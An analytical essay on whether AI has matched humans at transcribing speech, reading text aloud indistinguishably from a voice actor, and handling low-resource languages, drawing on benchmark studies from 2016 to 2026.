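Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020). The systems' average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. A typical American would probably have made fewer errors on the interviews with Black speakers, so the result is good evidence that commercial systems had not met the milestone by 2020.

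The recordings of Black speakers came from the CORAAL interviews, on which Whisper had an error rate of 16.2% in 2022. Accuracy had clearly improved a lot, even though the two studies used different samples and scoring rules. The gap between Black and white speakers may not have closed, however, because accuracy for white speakers was improving too.

A system can also meet the milestone while being less accurate for some groups. The survey compares it with a typical person, who finds unfamiliar accents harder to understand too. Unequal error rates are unfair to the people who get worse transcripts, but they count against the milestone only where a typical person would have done better.

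Recent comparisons suggest that machines often transcribe speech about as well as human listeners. *Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech* (Huisman, Popa and colleagues, 2026) tested native Dutch listeners and machines on the speech of children and older adults, and on Flemish, the Dutch spoken in Belgium. The machines did about as well as the listeners, and in some cases better. *Automated Speech Intelligibility Assessment Using AI-Based Transcription in Children with Cochlear Implants* found that an older Whisper model was about as accurate as untrained listeners on the speech of children, including some with hearing loss.

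Huisman and colleagues call their results preliminary, and none of these studies combines many accents with realistic noise. The 2024 test of non-native English is still the strongest evidence for the accent part of the milestone, but it used static rather than noise from a real place.

### Text that nobody said

When part of a recording is unclear, a listener usually leaves a gap, but a machine may invent a fluent sentence. In Patman and Chodroff's test, listeners tended to write fragments, while Whisper tended to complete the sentence with wrong information.

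Koenecke and colleagues found in *Careless Whisper* (2024) that about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained phrases or sentences with no basis in the recording. Of these invented passages, 38% were harmful, for example because they described violence. Invented passages were more common for people with aphasia, a language disorder, whose speech contains longer pauses.

Noise during pauses still caused transcription errors in 2026. Tay and colleagues inserted short bursts of noise between stretches of speech, leaving the words unchanged. The average error rate of their seven systems rose from 19.9% to 87.6% for English conversation. For Japanese and Korean conversation it went above 100%, so the transcripts must have contained a lot of extra text. For read English it rose only to 6.7%. An ordinary listener would recognize the bursts as noise and write nothing for them.

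Some transcripts also repeat the same words over and over. De Oliveira and colleagues found a Whisper transcript with more than 21 errors for every word spoken, which a typical person would never produce.

The usual scores don't fully reflect how bad this is. A listener who leaves out a five-word sentence gets five errors, the same as a machine that replaces it with five invented words. The reader can see that something is missing from the first transcript but has no reason to doubt the second. In a doctor's dictated note, writing "no allergies" where the recording was unintelligible is much more dangerous than leaving a blank.

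A machine can meet the milestone while making different kinds of mistakes from a person. If "as well as" refers to the number of words the machine gets right, the text it occasionally invents doesn't change the result much. But that invented text could delay the date by a year or more if the phrase refers to how far a reader can trust the transcript.

Developers can also reduce invented words by changing the model's design. Whisper's decoder can attend to any part of a 30-second segment at any time, so it doesn't have to move forward through the recording. Parakeet works through the audio in order and produces words as it goes, which makes long repetitions less likely. De Oliveira and colleagues found that Parakeet's transcripts were the most reliable of the systems they tested, and that Whisper models added the most extra words in loud noise. This suggests that by 2025 a well-funded lab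 could have built a system that invented far fewer words, though many products still had the problem.

### The earliest and latest defensible dates

The earliest defensible date is 2022. Whisper nearly matched professional transcribers that year, and its small Base model matched listeners in noise in a later test by de Oliveira and colleagues. Under the survey's definition of feasible, the date could be some months before Whisper's release that September. Whisper used a standard type of network and transcripts from the internet, so another rich lab could perhaps have built it sooner. But public systems from 2020 were far worse than listeners in noise, and nobody had yet shown that training on so much more data would bring them level.

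The evidence is stronger for a date in late 2023. Whisper large-v3, released that November, matched native listeners in pub noise and beat them in static. Whisper had also done well with non-native accents, at least in milder noise.

The latest defensible date is mid-2025. Anyone who finds a tie in one kind of noise too weak, or who worries about invented text, can point to Nvidia's Parakeet, released in May 2025. It made far fewer errors than people in the same noise, without Whisper's tendency to add text. The 2026 results on Flemish, children and older adults also make it less likely that machines do well only with the most familiar voices.

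For the task as worded, 2023 is the best single estimate, but one could also argue that the milestone is still unmet. Hoffner and colleagues found that people had a clear advantage in echoing rooms, and no test combines many accents with real background noise. The echo result comes from one Whisper model in German, though, and the survey question doesn't mention echo. Someone who requires the machine to cope with any noisy room could reasonably wait for a better test.

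## Can an expert listener still tell a synthetic reading from a voice actor?

An expert listener can probably still tell the difference, at least when the reading is long or dramatic, but there is little direct evidence. Since 2022, ordinary listeners in some tests have rated short synthetic recordings as highly as human ones, and by 2025 they often couldn't tell which were which. The survey's milestone is stricter because it specifies an expert listener and a voice actor. The best-known tests used untrained listeners, clips of a few seconds and often amateur readers.

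### From joined recordings to audio tokens

Before neural networks took over, engineers synthesized speech in two main ways. In one, they recorded a speaker for many hours and cut the recordings into small pieces, which software joined into new sentences. Every piece was real speech, but listeners could hear some of the joins. In the other, a statistical model predicted the sound's pitch and other features at five-millisecond intervals, and a program called a vocoder turned those features into audio. The result was smooth but often muffled.

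A few months after the first survey closed, *WaveNet* (van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues, 2016) described a network that generates the sound wave directly. A digital recording stores the wave as a list of numbers, at least 16,000 per second. WaveNet predicts each number from the ones before it, much as a translation system produces a sentence piece by piece.

Each number in an ordinary recording can take 65,536 values, so the team rounded each one to the nearest of 256 levels. The network also received a description of the text, including the speech sounds to make and the syllables to stress. Its main weakness was that it could use only the last 240 milliseconds of audio, about the length of a syllable. It sometimes stressed the wrong word until the team added a separate model that predicted the pitch over longer stretches.

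Google's Tacotron 2 learned directly from text and recordings, without the hand-designed description. Shen, Pang and colleagues (2017), in *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions*, split the job between two networks. The first turns letters into a spectrogram, the kind of sound-energy grid that Whisper turns into text. The second, a modified WaveNet, turns the spectrogram into a sound wave. The spectrogram has a new column every 12.5 milliseconds, so for a five-second sentence the first network produces 400 columns and the second produces 120,000 numbers.

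People can read the same sentence in many ways, which makes training harder. If a speaker ends some questions with a rising pitch and others with a falling one, a network trained to keep its average error small will aim somewhere between the two and sound flat. Shen and colleagues found that their spectrograms were too smooth, and blamed this kind of training.

Later systems choose one of the possible readings of a sentence instead of averaging them. In *NaturalSpeech* (2022), Tan, Chen and colleagues trained a Microsoft system to compress recordings into a simpler code and to predict a range of suitable codes from the text. To read a new sentence, the system draws one code from that range and converts it into audio. In *StyleTTS 2* (2023), Li, Han and colleagues applied a similar idea to the style of a sentence, which includes its rhythm, stress and speed. Their system starts from random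 numbers and refines them in a few steps into a style that suits the text. They also trained a second network to tell synthetic speech from real speech, and penalized the system for whatever that network detected.

Systems that predict audio tokens need far less recorded speech from the person they imitate. WaveNet and Tacotron 2 each learned an English voice from about 24 hours of one woman's recordings, while VALL-E 2, a Microsoft research system, can imitate a new speaker from a three-second sample. It uses existing compression software that turns each 13 milliseconds of sound into eight codes, or tokens (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *VALL-E 2*). The first token describes the sound coarsely, and the other seven add detail. One transformer predicts the coarse tokens in order from the text and the sample's tokens, and a second transformer predicts the rest. The new speech continues the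 sample, so it tends to keep the same voice. The system learned to do this from 50,000 hours of audiobooks read by about 7,000 people.

### How close the naturalness scores came

In tests of all five systems, paid or invited listeners heard single sentences and either rated each from 1 to 5 or compared it with a human recording. The mean opinion score is the average of the ratings. A negative side-by-side score in the table means listeners preferred the human recording.

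| System | Human reader | Mean opinion score, machine | Mean opinion score, human | Side-by-side score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaveNet (2016) | One professional | 4.21 | 4.55 | – |
| Tacotron 2 (2017) | One professional | 4.53 | 4.58 | −0.27 |
| NaturalSpeech (2022) | One audiobook volunteer | 4.56 | 4.58 | −0.01 |
| StyleTTS 2 (2023) | The same volunteer | – | – | +0.28 |
| StyleTTS 2 (2023) | Many speakers with various accents | – | – | −0.02 |
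| VALL-E 2 (2024) | 40 audiobook volunteers | – | – | +0.03 |
| VALL-E 2 (2024) | 60 speakers with various accents | – | – | +0.21 |

For WaveNet, eight native speakers rated each clip, and the team threw out about 40% of the ratings because the listeners had not worn headphones. The best older system, which joined pieces of recorded speech, scored 3.86 in English, so WaveNet roughly halved the gap to human speech. WaveNet came closer in Mandarin, where it scored 4.08 and human speech scored 4.21.

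Tacotron 2 scored almost as high as human recordings when people rated one clip at a time. In 800 side-by-side ratings on a scale from −3 to 3, Google's own raters had a small but statistically significant preference for the human, mostly because the machine occasionally mispronounced a word. The World Economic Forum's *Google has created an AI that sounds indistinguishable from humans* (2018) overstated this result in its headline. Shen and colleagues also checked Tacotron 2's readings of 100 sentences from another research team's test and found unnatural rhythm, stress or pitch in 23 of them and mispronunciations in six.

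Tan and colleagues thought that single ratings were too insensitive, and their results support this. An earlier system, VITS, scored 4.49 against 4.52 for the human recording, a difference that chance could explain, but listeners who heard the two side by side clearly preferred the human. The team therefore required at least 50 sentences and 20 native-speaking judges for each side-by-side test. NaturalSpeech was the first system to pass on these recordings, with a score of −0.01.

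For that result, the judges excluded human recordings with an odd rhythm, which favoured the human reader. Without this step, NaturalSpeech would have come out slightly ahead, at +0.09. But the exclusions also show that the human recordings were not uniformly good. They come from LibriVox, where volunteers read out-of-copyright books. A voice actor with a director would presumably have re-recorded the odd sentences.

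StyleTTS 2 was the first of these systems to beat the human recordings by a significant margin. Li and colleagues' raters preferred it to the human recordings by 0.28 points and to NaturalSpeech by 1.07. Such scores can't strictly be added or subtracted, but they suggest that the same raters would have put NaturalSpeech well below the human recordings. That casts doubt on the earlier tie between the two among Tan and colleagues' judges, which may not hold for other listeners and sentences.

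Twenty native speakers of American English rated the VALL-E 2 clips. Chen and colleagues claimed human parity only for the two sets of recordings they tested. A faster version of the system scored −0.17 on the audiobook sentences, so modest design changes could shift the score by more than the winning margin of 0.03.

Researchers compared two of these five systems with a professional speaker, and both scored lower than the speaker. But at least one other system, Google's PnG BERT from 2021 (cited by Li and colleagues), reached human level on private recordings of professional speakers. That makes it less likely that machines can match only amateurs, although the professionals were reading ordinary sentences, not performing.

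### Why a tie on short sentences falls short

Listeners who like two recordings equally may still know which one is synthetic, and short clips leave out much of what a voice actor does. The recordings used to test NaturalSpeech total nearly 24 hours of non-fiction, split into 13,100 clips that average under seven seconds. The audiobook clips for VALL-E 2 lasted between four and ten seconds. In a novel, an actor may have to keep five characters' voices distinct over ten hours, or read "That went well" as a joke because of an event on the previous page. Listeners who heard only that sentence could not judge whether the reading suited the context. Translation tests on isolated sentences had a similar flaw because they also left out the surrounding text.

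An expert also has more chances to notice a flaw in a longer reading. If 23% of Tacotron 2's sentences have unnatural rhythm, stress or pitch, and the flaws occur independently, a ten-sentence passage has a 93% chance of containing at least one. Even if a much better system had a noticeable flaw in only 2% of its sentences, a passage of 100 sentences, or about ten minutes of reading, would have an 87% chance of containing one. Human readers make mistakes too, so a flaw helps an expert identify synthetic speech only if it is a kind people rarely make.

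### What ordinary listeners can detect

The most detailed detection experiment used VITS, the system that Tan and colleagues had found almost level with a human on single ratings. In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) recruited 529 people online, 281 for English and 248 for Mandarin. Participants heard sentences read by a woman and by a VITS model trained on her voice. The English clips lasted up to ten seconds, and people could replay them as often as they liked. The top-scoring half earned a bonus.

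| Test | What listeners had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One clip at a time | Say whether the clip was real or fake | Spotted 73.0% of fakes and recognized 67.8% of real clips |
| Two versions of one sentence | Say which was fake | Right in 85.6% of pairs |

A person who guesses gets half of the pairs right, so 85.6% can be split into knowledge and luck. Suppose a listener hears a real difference in some share k of the pairs and guesses at the rest:

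share right = k + (1 − k) / 2

For a result of 85.6%, k is about 71%. Out of 100 pairs, such a listener hears the difference in 71, guesses at the other 29 and gets 14 or 15 of those right by luck. VITS was therefore easy to tell from the human when people could compare the two directly, even though its mean opinion score was almost the same. This is strong evidence that listeners can hear a difference even when naturalness scores are nearly tied.

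When listeners judge one clip at a time, the share of fakes they spot can mislead, because it also depends on how suspicious they are. Someone who calls every clip fake will spot 100% of the fakes. Mai and colleagues' listeners spotted 73% of the fakes and called 32% of the real clips fake, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. Knowing that some clips were fake probably made them more suspicious.

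The survey question doesn't specify whether the expert hears only one recording or hears both the synthetic reading and an actor's reading of the same text. An expert who hears only one has to rely on memories of other voices, while one who hears both can compare their breaths and pauses. A system could pass the first test years before it passed the second.

VITS dates from 2021, and later systems are harder to detect. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* that people correctly identified an AI voice about 60% of the time. This is better than guessing only if they called real voices fake less than about 60% of the time.

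Lavan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion that year in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*. Under some conditions, listeners could not accurately tell AI voices from human ones, and they tended to label voice clones as human. A few clones seemed more real than the people they copied, but AI voices as a whole did not sound more human than real people. The clones came from cheap tools that needed little recorded speech, so a well-funded lab could probably have done better.

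*Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026) tested whether practice helps listeners tell AI voices from real ones. They could not do so before or after a short training session, but after training their brains did respond differently to the two kinds of voice. The recordings must still have contained audible differences that the listeners could not yet use. Mai and colleagues had also found that hearing five fakes in advance improved people's results only slightly.

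These newer results explain why some researchers consider the matter settled. Lyu (2025), in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake*, argued that voice cloning had crossed the "indistinguishable threshold". This reasonably describes what an ordinary person hears in a short phone call, but it is a much less reliable guide to what a sound engineer would hear in a studio.

### Sounding human and sounding like a particular person

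The milestone depends only on whether a recording could pass for a voice actor's. The actor may be anyone, so a lab could use whichever voice its system reads best in. The recording doesn't have to sound like the person whose voice was copied, and that likeness wouldn't be enough, since a recognizable copy of a friend's voice can still sound synthetic.

Barrington and colleagues measured both qualities. People thought an AI voice and its original belonged to the same person about 80% of the time. This is a success for the cloning software, but it doesn't directly show whether the milestone has been met.

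VALL-E 2's similarity and naturalness scores also diverged. On recordings of speakers with various accents, listeners rated how closely each clip matched the voice in the sample, from 1 to 5. With three-second samples, VALL-E 2 scored 4.42 and a real recording of the same person scored 4.47. With ten-second samples, VALL-E 2 was clearly worse, at 3.95 to 4.74, but listeners still found it slightly more natural than the human. On audiobook sentences, its similarity score of 4.61 was higher than the real speaker's 4.13. People vary how they speak from one sentence to the next, so a machine that copies the sample closely can score higher than a real recording of the same person.

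*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 2,215 people. Participants found fake political speeches harder to spot with synthetic speech than with a voice actor's speech. The actor's voice was human, so people presumably noticed that it sounded less like the politician. Software therefore did better than an actor at impersonation, but the experiments didn't compare them at reading aloud.

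*Cortical-striatal brain network distinguishes deepfake from real speaker identity* found that fake voices only partly deceived listeners about who was speaking.

### Experts and long readings

None of these experiments provides results on how well sound engineers, voice actors or phoneticians can tell the recordings apart. The naturalness tests used native speakers, and Mai and colleagues recruited ordinary people through a website. Because an expert should hear at least as much as an untrained listener, such results can show that a system fails the milestone but not that it passes.

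Experts probably have some advantage. An engineer knows what audio compression sounds like, and an actor knows where a reader needs to breathe. But some obvious clues disappeared early. Van den Oord and colleagues noticed in 2016 that WaveNet had learned to imitate its speakers' breathing and mouth movements, and the recording's acoustics. If short training doesn't help people, as in the 2026 experiment, the remaining differences may be too subtle for many professionals to hear in a five-second clip.

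Evidence on long or dramatic readings is just as scarce. Tan and colleagues left expressive voices and long audiobooks to future work. VALL-E 2's developers trained it on audiobooks but tested it on single sentences. They found that its word error rate, as measured by a speech recognition system, rose from 0.9% with three-second samples to 3.3% with ten-second samples. They thought this was partly because transformers had trouble with long sequences. Picking the best of five attempts cut the rates to zero and 1.5%, which suggests that a lab could avoid many of the mistakes by generating each reading several times and keeping the best version.

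However, longer recordings may not always be easier to identify as real or fake. Mai and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which students found shorter clips easier to identify, but this is weak evidence because the experiment used only eight clips and few listeners.

Long tests also take a lot of expert time. If an expert hears a ten-minute story read once by an actor and once by a machine, and has to say which is which, each pair takes 20 minutes, so 100 judgments take more than 33 hours. With five-second clips, the same number would take under 20 minutes.

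Publishers have adopted synthetic narration without waiting for such a test. According to CJR's *All the News While Doing the Dishes* (2026), the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal*, *The New Yorker* and others now use it for articles. Listeners may see a note that an automated voice is reading. This shows that the voices are good enough for listening while doing chores, and people may accept a voice they know is synthetic.

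Opinion on audiobooks is more divided. The DAISY Consortium's *An Introduction to AI Speech* describes AI voices as clear and fluent, but calls it debatable whether they can match a human narrator's emotion and performance. In a prediction market on the need for human audiobook narrators, copied on the site Mantic, one participant thought AI narration still grated on many people, though perhaps not on more than half. Others asked how to judge whether human narrators were still necessary.

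### A public forecast

AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, which collects predictions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, includes "AI produces indistinguishable voice actor recordings by 2028", which closely resembles the milestone. On 26 June 2026 the timeline listed a 77% chance of this happening by January 2028, so the forecast was still unresolved on that date.

That short title doesn't specify an expert listener or the length of the recording. If forecasters had thought that a few seconds of speech and an ordinary listener were enough, they should have given a probability close to 100%, given the experiments published in 2025. They gave a lower one, probably because they expected a stricter test or were unsure how somebody would judge the result. It is still well above 50%, so they expected machines to pass soon if they hadn't already.

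### When was the milestone met?

The best-supported answer is that by about 2024 machines could produce short, neutral readings that an expert listener couldn't tell from a voice actor's, but this remains unproven for longer performances. The range of reasonable dates is wider than for translation or transcription because it depends on what counts as a "written passage" and on how much better experts are than other listeners at detecting synthetic speech.

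**The milestone was arguably met between 2024 and 2025.** The survey question asks for "a written passage", which could be a paragraph. A lab may choose its best voice, generate many versions and keep the most convincing one. By 2025 cheap voice clones fooled many listeners, and under the survey's definition of feasible, a better system could count even if nobody had built it. This argument assumes that experts do little better than the public and that good short readings can be extended to longer ones. Neither assumption is absurd, but the experiments don't test them.

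**The milestone was met only for short readings, between 2022 and 2025.** The 2022 date relies on NaturalSpeech's tie with a volunteer reader in May of that year. It is probably too early, because VITS had also come close to human speech when clips were rated one at a time, yet people could still pick it out most of the time when the two were paired. The detection experiments published in 2025 are better evidence. Their voices must have existed somewhat earlier, so 2024 is a sensible single estimate. That estimate is based on ordinary listeners, and testing a panel of experts with good headphones could move the date later.

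**On this view, the milestone was still unmet in December 2026 and will probably be met in 2027 or later.** It requires that an expert hear a machine and an actor each read the same whole chapter, with dialogue and changes of mood, and be unable to tell which is the machine. None of the systems described here has passed such a test. If the forecast on AI Digest's timeline is right, a system will more likely than not pass before January 2028. The weakness of this case is that published experiments lag behind the technology. Mai and colleagues' 2023 paper tested a system from 2021, and a lab may already have a synthetic narrator in 2026 that would pass.

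## Do the results hold for languages with little training data?

Mostly they don't. Machine translation into small languages is often poor, and in many African languages the best speech recognition systems still get about a quarter to a third of words wrong in unscripted speech. These failures may not mean the milestones were missed, because the survey questions don't clearly include such languages.

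### Which languages count?

If the "most popular languages" in the translation question are those with the most speakers, the question doesn't cover small languages and the 2024 estimate stands.

If "most" means a majority, machines could fail completely in Hausa and Burmese and still meet the milestone. With 100 languages on the list, they could fail in 47 others as well. This holds even if Hausa and Burmese count as popular, as sceptics can argue they do. Hausa has about 70 million speakers and Burmese about 33 million, according to Google's *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (2022), and Czech, which the question names, has far fewer.

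The questions about transcription and reading aloud don't specify a language. If one language is enough, the English results determine whether the milestones were met. If the questions are about human speech in general, the English results are weak evidence, because most people don't speak English. Under this broader interpretation, the transcription milestone was clearly unmet in 2026, and nobody has shown that machines have met the milestone for reading aloud. The one-language interpretation is probably closer to what respondents had in mind, since they took the survey in English and the best-known speech tests of the time were in English.

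### How developers add small languages

Most methods make up for the shortage of data in some languages by using data from languages that have more. *Scaling neural machine translation to 200 languages* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2024) describes a single Meta model that translates between any two of 200 languages. Meta first presented the model in *No Language Left Behind* (2022). Tags mark the source language and the target language. The same network is trained on all the languages, so training on one can improve translation of related languages.

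But unrelated languages can interfere with each other. To limit this, the developers split some layers into several smaller networks and used a gate to send each word piece to two of them. In the last layers of the decoder, the gate sent related languages to similar sets of networks.

Developers also have to keep languages with plentiful data from dominating training. Costa-jussà and colleagues trained software to recognize which language a web page is in. English made up 10.1% of their training data and Minangkabau, an Indonesian language, 0.06%. They sampled each language in proportion to p^0.3, where p is its share of the data. Although the data contained 168 times as much English as Minangkabau, English examples were used less than five times as often. The drawback is that a network trained repeatedly on the same few sentences may memorize them. For their translation model, the team added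 the language pairs most prone to this only late in training.

Another source of data is the web, where developers search for sentences that happen to be translations of each other. A network turns every sentence into a vector, and training places sentences with the same meaning close together, whatever their language. A bland sentence is close to many others, so closeness alone is a poor test. The score therefore compares the similarity of two sentences, x and y, with their similarity to their nearest neighbours:

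score(x, y) = cos(x, y) / average cosine with the nearest neighbours

The search scores a pair of sentences by dividing the cosine between their vectors by the average cosine between each sentence and its four closest sentences in the other language. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Costa-jussà and colleagues found that a cut-off of 1.06 worked best for most languages. A pair with a cosine of 0.80 passes with a score of 1.14 if the neighbours average 0.70, but fails with a score of 1.03 if they average 0.78. The search found more than 1.1 billion new sentence pairs for 148 languages.

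The team added back-translation, the method that CUBBITT's developers used for Czech. It works less well for languages with little training data, because the system that produces the artificial half of each sentence pair is poor. For languages with fewer than 100,000 sentence pairs, mining and back-translation together still raised scores for translation into English by 12.5 points out of 100.

Speech recognition has a similar shortage, because people have to transcribe the training recordings. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta system that first learns from 4.3 million hours of untranscribed speech. The network learns to pick the hidden parts of a recording from several candidates. This teaches it to represent speech sounds, so it then needs much less transcribed speech to learn to produce text.

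One version of the system can transcribe a new language without further training. A user supplies a few transcribed recordings in that language, and the model processes them together with the new recording. Keren and colleagues tested this on 32 languages left out of training. The character error rate, which is like the word error rate but counts letters, was 14.4% with ten examples, compared with 31.0% for a similar model without examples.

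German was one of the 32 languages. Without examples, the model wrote "vas komt als nekstes" for "was kommt als nächstes" ("what comes next"). With examples, it missed only one letter, writing "was komt als nächstes". German has many close relatives, so a more isolated language might gain less. Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues (2026) found in *WaxalNet* that for African languages a few examples were no substitute for training on the language itself.

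### How good are the translations?

Human raters gave Meta's 2022 model an average of 4.26 out of 5 across 55 language directions, and 38 of them averaged above 4. The scale mainly measures whether a translation keeps the meaning, and 3 is the lowest acceptable score. That focus on meaning suits the survey's milestone, but the raters didn't score translations by untrained bilinguals for comparison.

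*Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's newer system, which covers more than 1,600 languages. The researchers compared it with the strongest open model they could find for each translation direction. In the table, a "larger" language has at least a million translated sentences for training.

| Direction | Number tested | Omnilingual MT, out of 5 | Rival model, out of 5 |
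|---|---|---|---|
| Between larger languages | 16 | 4.03 | 3.45 |
| From larger to smaller | 18 | 2.99 | 1.61 |
| From smaller to larger | 15 | 3.26 | 2.69 |
| Between smaller languages | 8 | 2.96 | 2.66 |
| All | 57 | 3.38 | 2.67 |

Meta changed both the scale and the choice of languages after 2022, so the lower average doesn't mean translation got worse. The developers call a score of 4 "really good" and say their system is only halfway from the rival's score to 4. An untrained bilingual would presumably score above 3 when translating in either direction. However, the rivals were open models, and the best commercial systems might have scored higher.

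The ratings include several Indigenous languages of Mexico. Both systems got the lowest possible score on most of their translations from Spanish to Tzotzil and from Purepecha to Spanish. The new system made one of its largest gains in translating from Spanish to Alacatlatzala Mixtec.

Raters can't cover 1,600 languages, so Alastruey and colleagues used an automatic score to predict how people would rate Bible translations into English. Out of 1,560 languages, about 130 reached a predicted score of 3.5, which they call good. About 440 reached 2.5, the level at which most sentences keep their core meaning. The 2022 model reached that level in 221. The Bible is a favourable test because it makes up most of the translated text in many small languages. The developers didn't make a similar count for translation out of English because they didn't trust any automatic score enough.

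General language models have the same weakness. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) compares results on seven tasks in 14 African languages and finds that translation into those languages is notably harder than the other tasks. The models it covers, such as GPT-4.1, are no longer the best available.

Small specialized systems can also beat much larger ones. For *Ibom NLP* (2025), bilingual native speakers rated translations from minority Nigerian languages into English. For Anaang and Efik, most raters scored a small model trained on those languages more than 20 points above Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. For Ibibio, they slightly preferred Gemini.

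Results for Indian languages were better even before the newest models. *IndicTrans2* (2023) covers the 22 languages listed in India's constitution. Raters scored its translations for 16 of them, from Bengali and Hindi to Bodo and Santali, and most of the 16 came close to 4 out of 5.

### How good are the transcripts?

Keren and colleagues report a character error rate of 10% or less for 1,237 of 1,570 languages. The rate was that low for only 195 of the 546 languages with under ten hours of transcribed speech.

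A 10% character error rate can still mean a bad transcript. The transcript "was komt als nächstes" is missing one letter, which gives a character error rate of about 5% but a word error rate of 25%, because one of the four words is wrong. The recordings also make the task easier, because for most of the smaller languages they come from a collection of people reading religious texts. One version of the system had a character error rate of 2.9% on that collection and 20.3% on recordings that Meta had newly commissioned, though the languages also differed.

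Unscripted speech is harder. Olufemi and colleagues tested Meta's largest Omnilingual model, as released, on recordings of people describing pictures in 19 African languages. They then trained a smaller version on similar recordings in each language.

| Language | Word error rate, as released | Word error rate, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Luganda | 31.9% | 11.2% |
| Malagasy | 21.8% | 11.7% |
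| Amharic | 34.1% | 25.0% |
| Lingala | 35.3% | 30.1% |
| Wolaytta | 85.2% | 36.6% |
| Ikposo | 84.3% | 69.2% |
| Average of all 19 | 52.3% | 31.5% |

After training, only Luganda and Malagasy had error rates below 20%. Whisper, which had roughly matched people in English, had error rates between 78% and 117% in the four tested languages it supports. *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026) reports error rates above 100% for all five versions of Whisper tested in Bambara, a language of Mali. It reports much better results for Meta's systems, which had been trained on a little Bambara.

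*AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) tested newer systems on conversations, interviews and podcasts in 14 African languages. Sahara-v2 had the lowest average word error rate, 23.8%, compared with 32.1% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The three researchers work for Intron Health, which makes Sahara-v2. They also used their best model's errors to find faulty recordings to remove, which may have helped that model a little. The best system for each language had an error rate of about 7% in Kinyarwanda and Swahili, 27% in Hausa and 35% in Fulani. The best rate was below 20% in four of the 14 languages.

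They didn't test listeners on the same recordings, so it is unclear how far these systems are from a typical person's accuracy. A native speaker would very likely get more than three-quarters of the words right in a clear Hausa interview. But in a language without settled spelling, two careful people may write the same sentence differently, which raises the measured error rate for both people and machines. Inconsistent transcripts may be one reason training helped so little in Ikposo.

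There is even less evidence for reading aloud. The listening tests described earlier used mainly English and some Mandarin. To test the milestone in Hausa or Tzotzil, researchers would need a voice actor and expert listeners who speak the language.

### Why "as good as a human" is hard to test

Much of the evidence on small languages comes from one test set, FLORES. It contains about 3,000 English sentences from Wikipedia's sister sites, with human translations into more than 200 languages. Meta required a quality score of at least 90 out of 100 for each language, but later audits found many bad translations.

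In *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025), Taguchi, Mai and colleagues asked a native speaker of each of four languages to check 50 sentences. A critical error is one that makes the translation unusable.

| Language | Correct translations, out of 50 | Translations with critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 34 | 4 |
| Asante Twi (Ghana) | 27 | 0 |
| South Azerbaijani (Iran) | 12 | 1 |
| Jinghpaw (Myanmar) | 1 | 13 |

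In one English sentence, police asked protesters to move back onto the pavement because traffic was building up. In the Jinghpaw translation, somebody tells people to organize the houses that blocked the way. Each language had only one judge, who may have been strict, and even the Japanese translations scored badly. But strictness can't explain why only one sentence in 50 was correct.

Some sentences were hard for anyone to translate. The Jinghpaw speaker knew of no accepted word for a "pit stop" in motor racing, or for spring, since the region doesn't have four seasons. Taguchi and colleagues also found that systems trained on good, natural Jinghpaw scored poorly on FLORES but much better on the researchers' own test. A low score may therefore be due as much to flaws in the test as to poor translation.

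Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages*, had native speakers correct the translations. In Hausa, they changed 63% of one part of the test set and 7% of another. They suspected that many of the Hausa translations were machine output, because some of the odd word choices matched Google Translate's. The name Planned Parenthood, for example, had become "Iyayen Tsararru", a word-for-word rendering of "planned parents". About a fifth of the Zulu sentences needed corrections, as did 6% to 8% of those in Northern Sotho and Xitsonga.

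Human raters can avoid relying on flawed Hausa reference translations when a machine translates from English, because they can compare its output with the English original. When the machine translates from Hausa into English, the flawed Hausa is the source text, so even a perfect translation of it would differ from the English original.

Qualified raters are also scarce. *Ibom NLP* used three native speakers per language and dropped a fourth language, Oro, because its raters barely agreed. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) also finds that agreement between human raters falls sharply for low-resource languages. If raters can't agree on which of two translations is better, their scores can't show whether a machine translates as well as a person.

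Machine translations have also entered the training data. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, studied 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages, collected from the web between 2017 and 2020. They grouped sentences that were translations of each other. The groups typically covered four languages for sentences in the ten languages with the most data, and almost nine for sentences in the ten with the least. Translations in larger groups scored worse on an automatic measure of quality, which suggests that machines produced them in bulk, probably for pages that earn money from advertisements.

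Machine-translated text on the web is a particular problem for mining sentence pairs. Thompson and colleagues found that LASER, a network that turns sentences into vectors, gives machine translations higher scores for similarity to the original than human ones. Meta's 2022 project mined its sentence pairs with an extension of LASER, so the mining may have favoured the output of older translation systems. This concern doesn't apply to languages that no translation service covered at the time, because the web couldn't have contained many machine translations into them.

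Dialects and spelling also complicate the test sentences. Abdulmumin and colleagues list complaints that the FLORES sentences for Moroccan and several other kinds of Arabic were nearly identical to Standard Arabic, and that some of the Cantonese was really Mandarin. In the Zulu sentences, January appeared as "January", "uJanuwari" and "uMasingana". The South Azerbaijani judge marked spelling errors in 29 of 50 sentences, many of them involving an invisible character that separates letters, although writers of the language differ in how they use it. A machine translation with a different but acceptable spelling would get a lower automatic score.

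### Languages served and people served

Machine translation and speech recognition work for only a small share of the world's 7,000 or so languages. Translations into English are predicted to be good for 130 languages, about 2% of the total, and passable for 440, or 6%. Speech recognition has a low character error rate for 1,237 languages, about 18%.

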